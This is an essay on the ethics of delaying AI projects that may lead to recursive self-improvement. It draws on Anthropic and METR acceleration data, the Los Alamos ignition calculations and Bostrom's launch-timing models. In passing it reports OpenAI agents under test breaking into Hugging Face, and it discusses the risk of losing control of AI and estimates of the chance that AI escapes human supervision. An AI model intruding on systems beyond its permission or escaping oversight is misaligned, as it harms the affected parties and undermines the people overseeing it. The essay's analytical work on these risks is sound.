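# The ethics of delaying a possibly dangerous AI project when its developers are unsure it is safe

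## The choice developers face and the terms needed to discuss it

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to do part of the research behind the next ones. If this practice goes far enough, an AI system could design and train its own successor with no human help, and that successor could do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Some fear it would lead to a system that people can no longer correct or switch off, while others think this prospect is unlikely or exaggerated. The ethical question is whether developers should continue, slow down or stop while nobody knows who is right.

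The decision about whether to delay tends to come up in undramatic circumstances. A team has a model that does well on its tests and mostly behaves as the engineers intend, with a few lapses they can't fully explain. The next step might be a larger training run, or giving the model more of the team's own research to do. It would probably go fine, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

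*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes two possible outcomes. Models might become good enough at research to solve alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. Or the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Favaro and Clark add that developers may be unable to build the tools that would show which of the two is happening. So a team can't rely on a plan to go ahead and stop at the first sign of trouble, because that sign may not come.

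### Partial and full self-improvement

When AI research is partly automated, AI systems do much of the work while people choose the directions and judge the results. When it is fully automated, no human takes part in designing the next system, and people only check the result. In both cases, a better model does more of the work, so the next model arrives sooner and does more still, and each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps build another.

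People slow down the partial form. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up limit the overall pace, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where Claude produced code faster than staff could review it, so human review became the bottleneck.

Anthropic's early risk assessment came close to treating full automation as the only concern. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the assessment in May and objected that its argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The objection seems right, because a laboratory could lose much of its time for checking while humans were still nominally in charge.

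### How far it had gone by late 2026

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company concedes that line counts measure quantity over quality.

An experiment from April 2026 illustrates partial automation. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written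 the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Unlike the partial form, the full form would require AI to pick the problem, and here the evidence is thinner. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude judged the models' answers against the researchers' choices. Anthropic's best model of April 2026 beat the human's choice 64% of the time, against 51% for its best model of November 2025. Because the researcher had gone wrong in all of these moments, the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. On 127 others, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

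All of this is the company's own account. The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on November 5. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers reviewed internal test scores, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by then.

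The figure depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. The philosopher Toby Ord also reached 1.4, by a different route. Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually produce a one-off jump that one shouldn't mistake for a faster trend. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that test scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* covers the exchange.

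Shlegeris may well be right, but outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts model access and usage credits from the companies it examines. The speed-up is probably real, but its size is unsettled. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, and nobody has shown that the speed-up extends to messier work.

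If the pace of progress did double, that implies a much larger change in the researchers' daily work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates the size of that change in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall capability is roughly training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast for overall progress to double its pace, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, as in a simple economic model where output follows the square root of each, and experimental computing gets no extra boost. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out faster, which raises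 the figure to perhaps ten.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain from AI at around twelve times. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it is weaker support than it looks because earlier METR research found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

None of this is the full form. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but thought the pace could accelerate further by default. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

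Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold that is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August 2026 the company reported a factor below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its share offering documents, Anthropic first said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted by Cotra. According to 80,000 Hours, the company concedes in its latest filing that it has crossed the threshold.

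### What a developer can delay

From here on, "delay" means any deliberate postponement of a step in a project. A pause is a delay that stops a whole line of work until a set date or until the developer meets some condition. Which step a developer postpones matters as much as how long the delay lasts.

The first step is pretraining, the longest and most computation-heavy stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. WPXI reported that Anthropic delayed pretraining its newest model from November 2026 to January. Later training shapes how the model behaves and teaches it to carry out long tasks. Staff can then use the model inside the company, and the company may later release it to customers.

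Public debate is mostly about whether to release a model, and for some dangers that is the right focus. A model that finds security holes, for example, is more dangerous when anyone can rent it. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) recounts how, in April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model that had found more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities. But Anthropic went on using the model for research while keeping it from the public. In March 2026, Anthropic had polled 130 people on its research teams about the model, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with it as with no AI.

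The same holds for the models that METR examined. The Indian Express attributes the acceleration to unreleased internal systems, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Withholding them from customers did not stop each model from helping to build the next. Withholding a model also doesn't protect anyone if it misbehaves before it goes on sale. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

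Another drawback of withholding a release is that outsiders lose sight of what is going on. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the speed-up is visible only if you count the internal models. Anyone following only the public models could reasonably have concluded that nothing had changed apart from a single jump.

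So a developer worried about losing control has to consider acting at an earlier stage. Keeping a finished model out of the company's own research interrupts the loop, but somebody still has to run the model to test it, and it could still be stolen. Postponing training keeps the stronger model from existing at all. Proposals for regulation have also shifted toward earlier stages. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for governments to have the power to block the deployment of models that fail safety tests. By the time of the pretraining delay, he was calling for limits on training as well.

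### Risk and uncertainty

A decision involves risk, in the narrow sense, when the probability of a bad outcome is not in dispute. For example, an insurer with records of a million houses can estimate fairly well how many will burn next year, though not which ones. Under uncertainty, informed people disagree about the probability, and no record exists that would settle it. A first attempt at recursive self-improvement involves uncertainty because there are no earlier attempts to count.

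Opinions vary widely. Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year, and that such systems would then probably take over. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, responding to Anthropic's June essay, told Scientific American "I don't really see the cause for concern", while Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complained of a "hype train".

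Those remarks predate METR's November findings, which made several people more alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks professionally, had expected research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and afterwards said he had been seriously wrong. People can try to measure the speed of research, but the chance of losing control of a system that doesn't exist yet is much harder to estimate. There is no obvious reason to trust anyone's estimate of that chance more than Greenblatt's old estimate of the speed-up.

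Suppose one adviser puts the chance of disaster at 1% and another at 50%. The average, about 25%, may be the best number available if the team must decide today, but it leaves out the disagreement. Further study might show which adviser is right, and the team could then go ahead or abandon the project on better grounds. Delay can therefore be useful even if it makes the system no safer, provided the team spends the time on research that could settle the disagreement. If the risk were known to be 25%, like the chance of rolling a one on a four-sided die, further study would change nothing, and the team could improve the odds only by altering the project.

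### What the team has to settle

The first question is whether the developers have a duty to delay, or whether delay is only prudent or generous. Going ahead would expose people to a chance of harm they never agreed to. It isn't obvious whether this is wrong when the chance is small, or whether good intentions could justify it.

A delay may give developers time to do safety research or gather better information. It also postpones the system's benefits, such as faster medical research, and may let another developer take the lead. Anthropic accepts that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing", but warns that one which lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

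People who work on these systems are sometimes frightened by them. The third question is whether their fear counts as a reason to stop, as evidence about the danger, or as neither. Physicists who built the atomic bomb and biologists who first spliced genes faced versions of these questions, but the physicists could better calculate the risks, and the stakes in gene splicing were smaller.

Any estimate of the losses from delaying or proceeding depends on whose losses count, and philosophers disagree about this. On a person-affecting view, only benefits and harms to people who already exist count. On an impersonal view, people who might exist later count too, so preventing their existence is itself a loss. The difference matters most for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Take a project that would cure a common disease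 some years sooner but carries a small chance of killing everyone. Someone with a person-affecting view would weigh the patients alive today whom the cure would save against the eight billion people who might die. Someone with an impersonal view would also count all the future generations who would otherwise have been born.

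## Los Alamos, 1942–1946: going ahead after calculating the risk of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked the others what such a bomb would do to the air. The group was already considering a stronger weapon, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse. If the bomb started a few of these reactions, their heat might start more, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

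Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to go and see his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He found it "incredibly unlikely". Horgan prints Bethe's account, from a 1991 interview, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In that account, Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back.

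Teller still had a colleague, Emil Konopinski, go over the problem more thoroughly at Los Alamos. On July 16, 1945, the laboratory exploded the first bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. Beforehand, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that morning that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. But James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, wrote afterwards that the flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the air had ignited.

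### The physical argument

The fullest surviving version of the calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so it is only indirect evidence of what the physicists had worked out beforehand. A fire spreads only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it, so the report compares these two rates to determine whether burning nitrogen could ever spread.

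Nitrogen nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, so they fuse readily only when they collide very fast, which requires enormous temperatures. Nobody had measured how often such collisions would cause fusion. To estimate the energy gained, the three physicists therefore assumed that practically every sufficiently energetic collision would cause fusion, and that all the energy released would stay where it could heat more air. They chose both assumptions because each exaggerated the danger.

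Hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, the electrons give it off as radiation, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The physicists calculated that, at every temperature, the air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could produce it.

The safety margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at around 100 billion degrees the energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than a hundred metres across to that temperature, because fast particles would escape from a smaller one before they could react. The physicists estimated that this would take over a thousand tonnes of bomb material, all of it burned completely, whereas the Trinity bomb contained a few kilograms. In a fireball that large, the escaping light would also collide with electrons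 and carry off still more of their energy, a process called the Compton effect.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's main finding, that no self-sustaining chain of reactions "is likely to be started". There is more doubt on the report's last page than in the popular retellings. Konopinski and his colleagues left open a "distant probability" that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations.

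Two other arguments led to the same conclusion. Bethe (1946) had already published a case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. Most of a bomb's weight is inert material, which the explosion also has to heat, so the surrounding air reaches only about a million degrees. The centres of ordinary stars contain the same elements as air and water and are at about 20 million degrees, yet they burn over millions or billions of years without exploding. Bethe acknowledged that astronomers infer the temperatures inside stars partly from theory, and he treated the comparison only as supporting evidence. He thought the bombs safe "by enormous margins", but he wanted a new review before anyone tested an improved design.

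Batzel (1975) reported in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that his staff at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, had redone the calculation with modern computers and newly measured reaction rates. They simulated a 375-megaton bomb and assumed that nitrogen fused far more readily than any measurement allowed. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy, and Batzel called ignition "completely impossible".

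The fear of igniting the atmosphere was unfounded, and later evidence has made that clearer. Whether the team acted well in 1945 depends instead on what they knew then. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from a 1959 magazine interview in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday supplement. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote there that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was above about three in a million. The calculated figure came out slightly lower, and the work continued. Philip Ball relates this version in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

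There are good reasons to doubt that the limit existed. Ball points out that many of Compton's quotations in the interview repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the conversation took place. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. Ignition, he wrote, "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The LA-602 calculation supports him insofar as it compares energy gains with losses and contains no probability of disaster. It is unclear where a figure just under three in a million would have come from.

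Still, Bethe's denial is better evidence of what Bethe believed than of what Compton believed. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and that the possibility of igniting the atmosphere kept troubling Compton for years. If that is right, a senior official responsible for the project was still worried while his subordinates had the evidence that should have reassured him.

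Whether or not Compton used this limit, it can be expressed in expected deaths. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all is equivalent, on average, to about 7,000 deaths, and a one in three million chance to fewer than 800. Either figure might look tolerable compared with the deaths in a world war, but both leave out everyone who might have lived later. On the impersonal view, the loss is much larger, so the limit would have to be much lower. In Buck's account, Compton seems to have felt something like this, since he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", though this is hard to reconcile with accepting any risk of it at all.

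### What the team owed

The physicists did several things right. Teller raised an embarrassing question and his colleagues investigated it. They turned a vague fear into a comparison of two quantities, and assumed the worst where they lacked data. This does not seem to have delayed the project, because the theorists could check their calculations during the three years it took to build the bomb. A team that can investigate a possible catastrophe with so little delay has very little excuse not to.

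Their review was much less impressive. As far as the surviving accounts show, they asked nobody outside the project. The people who checked the argument were building the bomb, and the government kept LA-602 classified until 1973. Secrecy ruled out a public debate, but it did not prevent a private review by trusted physicists who had no part in the work, or a briefing for civilian leaders. The problem of asking the people at risk for their consent is discussed later, in the surgery comparison.

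In 1946, when the Navy was about to explode a bomb under water, Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize for physics that year, objected that the sea might ignite. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that human imagination is a poor guide in unexplored territory, and that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. Bethe had answers about the physics, but Bridgman was also questioning how much anyone should trust an argument that nobody has yet had the chance to test.

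### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put that complaint into mathematical form. An expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. To get the actual risk, one has to add the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows anyway:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

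The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a team calculates a risk of 1 in a million. The argument looks solid, so the team puts the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000 and guesses that a flaw would mean a 1% chance of disaster. The first term is then almost exactly 1 in a million. The second is 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, mostly from the possible flaw. A project that seemed to be within Compton's supposed limit of three in a million would be well over it.

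Improving the calculation would barely help here, since even reducing the first term to zero would only lower the total from 11 to 10 in a million. But if independent reviewers who could catch nine out of ten serious flaws looked and found none, the chance of a remaining flaw would drop to roughly 1 in 10,000 and the total to about 2 in a million, which is within the limit. This is the strongest reason to think the Los Alamos team owed the world an outside review, and it holds even if the reviewers were no wiser than Bethe.

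A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading journals get. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The chance of disaster given a flaw is far less certain. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, the total risk would be 2 in a million, and if it were 10%, 101 in a million. The answer depends mostly on the quantity that people know least about, so the formula is more useful for exposing false confidence than for producing a figure to act on.

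Physicists have faced the same problem with particle accelerators, which some people feared might create black holes or convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is that reliable. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues used an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which allows a total risk of about 1.5 in 10 million for a population of 6.5 billion. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to stay below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

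One objection is that a flawed argument might also overstate the danger. That is true in general, but when a calculated risk is close to zero, there is almost no room for it to be too high. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and his co-authors reply that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping one is just as likely to cause it. This reply seems adequate for pencils, but it depends heavily on one's judgement of what is plausible, and Bethe considered nitrogen fires similarly implausible.

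Some flaws in safety arguments matter more than others. An accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, had run for five years on a safety report that relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions so far when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the experiment was safe despite the flaw in the argument.

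A later hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, ended worse. The United States conducted it in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. The bomb's designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Press reports from that spring, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, gave slightly different figures, with 4 to 6 megatons expected and about 14 reached. The designers understood the general theory, but they had left out of their model the reactions of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel, and these reactions supplied most of the energy. Fallout drifted over inhabited islands and onto a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

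Some of the best nuclear physicists in the world made this calculation knowing that the stakes were high, and they were wrong by a factor of about two to four. Their error doesn't show that the ignition calculation was equally fragile. An error of that size would have wiped out the thin margin at 100 billion degrees, but no bomb could get the air nearly that hot. At the temperatures an actual bomb produced, the margin was many powers of ten. The example is therefore good evidence that the chance of a flaw is not negligible, even in hard science, but weaker evidence that a flaw in the ignition argument would have been fatal.

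### Rotblat and the missing rival

Compton and Oppenheimer had decided to continue despite the fear of ignition, because German scientists might build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had come to Los Alamos from Britain for the same reason. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare use one.

He was never very confident in this reason. In an interview in *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled thinking from early on that his presence was not really justified, since the Germans seemed unlikely to succeed. He stayed because they might find a shortcut. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

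In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat asks why others who had joined for the same reason did not leave too. The most common answer he heard was scientific curiosity about whether their predictions would come true. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about it and were content to let someone else decide. He was writing from memory after forty years, and he had an obvious interest in the contrast between himself and those who stayed. At least one of the reasons he lists, ending the war with Japan, was a serious aim, but it was different from stopping Hitler and needed its own justification.

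Rotblat objected to the bomb's purpose and didn't mention the atmosphere, but his case still bears on the ignition risk. Germany had been defeated more than two months before the Trinity test. If only the prospect of a Nazi bomb could justify a small chance of ending the world, nothing justified taking that chance at Trinity. Someone might reply that by July 1945 the physicists were sure there was no such chance. Bethe clearly was, but that defense of the test relies on the calculation alone, and the German threat is no longer part of it.

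If a rival's work is the only justification for a dangerous project, the justification ends when the rival stops, so somebody has to keep checking. Rotblat stayed for most of a year because the Germans might have found a shortcut, and he left only after definite news that the German project had ended. By then the Los Alamos project had thousands of staff and a new enemy. The security service also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he could not prompt them to reconsider. AI developers today make a similar argument about rival companies and China. They could at least state in advance what evidence about those rivals would change their minds.

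Rotblat wrote of a similar situation in the future, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way."

### Why AI developers have no such calculation

The Los Alamos physicists could calculate the risk because they had a specific mechanism and a well-tested theory of it. They knew which quantities mattered, they could put upper limits on the ones they hadn't measured, and they had the stars as a natural experiment. Developers of self-improving AI have no accepted theory that connects things they can measure, such as test scores or the rate of misbehaviour, to the probability that people lose control of a later system.

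The flawed-argument formula matters most when somebody claims that a risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues note that if the calculated risk is already around 10%, a small allowance for error makes hardly any difference. With AI, the larger problem is how far the estimates disagree. The formula would start to matter if a company announced that the chance of losing control of its next model was one in a million.

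Some researchers want companies to attempt the calculation anyway. In 2025 Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that developers estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI system escapes human control. The group had studied games, including debates, in which a weaker model tries to supervise a stronger one, and measured how the weaker model's success falls as the gap between them widens. Developers can measure this too, but a supervisor's record in a debating game may be a poor guide to its record against a system with real access to computers and money. If a calculation assumes that the game is a good guide, the chance that the calculation is flawed is much higher than 1 in 1,000.

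To make such an estimate more trustworthy, Ord and his co-authors suggest that independent teams repeat it by different methods and that a separate group try to show that the project is dangerous. They also recommend testing the method on smaller, more common accidents. AI now has a record of these, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A method that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million should also be able to predict how often smaller escapes like that one will happen, and developers could check the prediction within months.

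## Bostrom's 2026 model: how long to wait when waiting also costs lives

The Los Alamos theorists checked their calculations while others built the bomb, so the checking caused almost no delay. Making an AI system safer, by contrast, may mean postponing it, and if the system would have produced new medicines, people it could have saved will die in the meantime. How long to wait depends on how quickly the danger falls, how many people die while it does, and whose losses count.

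### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) started from the impersonal view, which counts people who might exist later. He imagined a civilization spreading through the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which has roughly ten trillion stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, each second of delay in settling the region would forfeit more than ten trillion potential lives. He concluded that utilitarians should still put safety first, even though losses this large seem to give them an overwhelming reason to hurry.

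His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose a civilization could use them for one billion years, and every year is worth the same. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point gains 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years' worth of civilization. Starting a year late loses at most one year's worth. More exactly, if the chance of success rises from P to P + 0.01 and the start slips by d years out of a total of T, the delay pays as long as

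(P + 0.01) × (T − d) > P × T

d can be about 10 million years if P is close to 100%, and almost 20 million years if P is 50%. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by one part in a hundred million.

These figures depend on valuing distant years as much as near ones. With a discount of only 0.1% a year and a 50% chance of success, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 20 years.

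Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view. If nobody alive today would live to see those galaxies, extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But some people might live long enough to benefit if medicine could stop ageing. They would want the technology soon, so that it arrives before they die. He said that someone with this view must balance speed against safety, but he didn't calculate the right balance.

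### Now or never

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal one for future work. Because about 170,000 people already die every day, he thinks building superintelligence is better compared to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest model allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

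(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The 97% figure, which has attracted a lot of attention, is the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising in a model with no option of waiting and no allowance for caution or fairness. Bostrom denies that this level of risk is acceptable, and he says that his analysis as a whole doesn't support any particular policy.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same inequality would give a limit of 33%. That is still far more risk than most people would tolerate from any other technology, so superintelligence could raise life expectancy despite a large risk even if it didn't come close to ending ageing.

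### When to stop waiting

Waiting makes sense if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. To find the best time to launch, let p be the current chance that a launch kills everyone, and suppose this chance falls at a steady rate k, so that each year's research removes about the same share of the remaining risk. In Bostrom's model, people die at a rate m0 of 1/40 (0.025) a year before the launch and m1 of 1/1,400 (about 0.0007) a year after a successful one.

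Waiting a little longer changes expected life in three ways. Research lowers the risk by kp per year, and a successful launch is worth 1/m1 years (1,400), so the gain is kp/m1. Some people die while waiting, at the rate m0, and each loses a chance of 1 − p at those 1,400 years, which costs m0(1 − p)/m1. Everyone else also gets a year of ordinary life, which adds 1. Waiting pays as long as

kp/m1 + 1 > m0(1 − p)/m1

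Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in p turns this into a rule. Launch when p has fallen to

p\* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

Since p only falls, waiting longer never raises life expectancy once p is below p\*. In his appendix, Bostrom gets the same result by setting the derivative of total life expectancy with respect to launch time to zero. The optimal launch time is t = (1/k) × ln[p0(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1)], where p0 is the initial risk. This is exactly how long the risk takes to fall from p0 to p\*. His tables give safety progress as a yearly percentage, which differs slightly from k, so the table below includes both. It assumes an initial risk of 50%.

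| Rate k | Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | none |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 32% | 8.7 years |
| 0.08 | 7.7% | 23% | 9.6 years |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 86% | 1.2% | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are in the middle of the table, where research progresses at a moderate rate. When research is very slow, people die faster than the risk falls, so the model doesn't favor waiting for a safer system that most of them won't live to see. When research is very fast, it soon removes most of the danger, and reducing the remaining risk doesn't justify many more deaths from waiting. A short wait can therefore mean that the research is nearly finished or that it has little hope of helping in time. If k is zero, the rule gives the 97% threshold again.

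These launches are risky, with almost a one in five chance of killing everyone in the ten-year case. The value of k is also unknown, a problem that Gan's model, discussed later, addresses.

Increasing the benefit of success changes the best time to launch less than one might expect. If successful launches made people practically immortal, the launch threshold at k = 0.1 would rise only from 19.4% to 20%. Bostrom makes the same point about quality of life. However good life after a successful launch might be, waiting is still worthwhile when the risk is high and falling quickly, because it makes people more likely to reach that life. Reducing the benefit has a larger effect. If success added only 20 years of life, the best wait at k = 0.1 would be about 20 years instead of 9.5.

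### What six weeks cost

A delay of six weeks is easier to judge than one of ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 7.1 million people die in six weeks, or roughly 0.09% of the eight billion alive. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.09 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.91%, saves about the same number of people on average. By this crude count, a six-week delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than 0.09 points.

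The count assumes a working superintelligence would prevent every death from the day of its launch, or at least that a six-week delay would postpone the end of ordinary mortality by six weeks. It treats every death as equally bad and leaves out future generations and any suffering the technology could have relieved. It also assumes the whole world waits. If a rival launches on the original date, the delay causes very few deaths, but it may not prevent an extinction either.

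Most of these assumptions make the delay look more harmful than it probably is. If there were only an even chance that a six-week delay in the laboratory meant a six-week delay in hospitals, the break-even point would drop to about 0.045 points. Still, a pause may not reach even this lower point if its organizers can't describe how it would reduce the risk at all.

Bostrom's own model requires a larger reduction in risk to justify waiting. If the risk is 10%, a six-week delay would have to lower it by about 0.25 percentage points. Most of the difference arises because he simplifies by giving everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, to get an average of 40 remaining years. That implies 200 million deaths annually among the people now alive. The actual number is about 62 million, because most people are young enough to have a low risk now and a high one later. His figures therefore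 overstate deaths during short delays roughly threefold, and with realistic death rates the best waits would be longer than those in the table.

### Impatience and caution

Someone who cares less about the distant future has less to gain from a 1,400-year life. Bostrom models this with a discount rate, which reduces the value of each later year by a fixed percentage. At 3% a year, the 9.5-year wait becomes 11.6 years, because the centuries of life that success would bring are now worth little, while an early death from a failed launch is almost as great a loss as before.

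The effect of discounting reverses if life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement. If each year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year now, the same 3% discount shortens the best wait from 9.3 years to 6.7.

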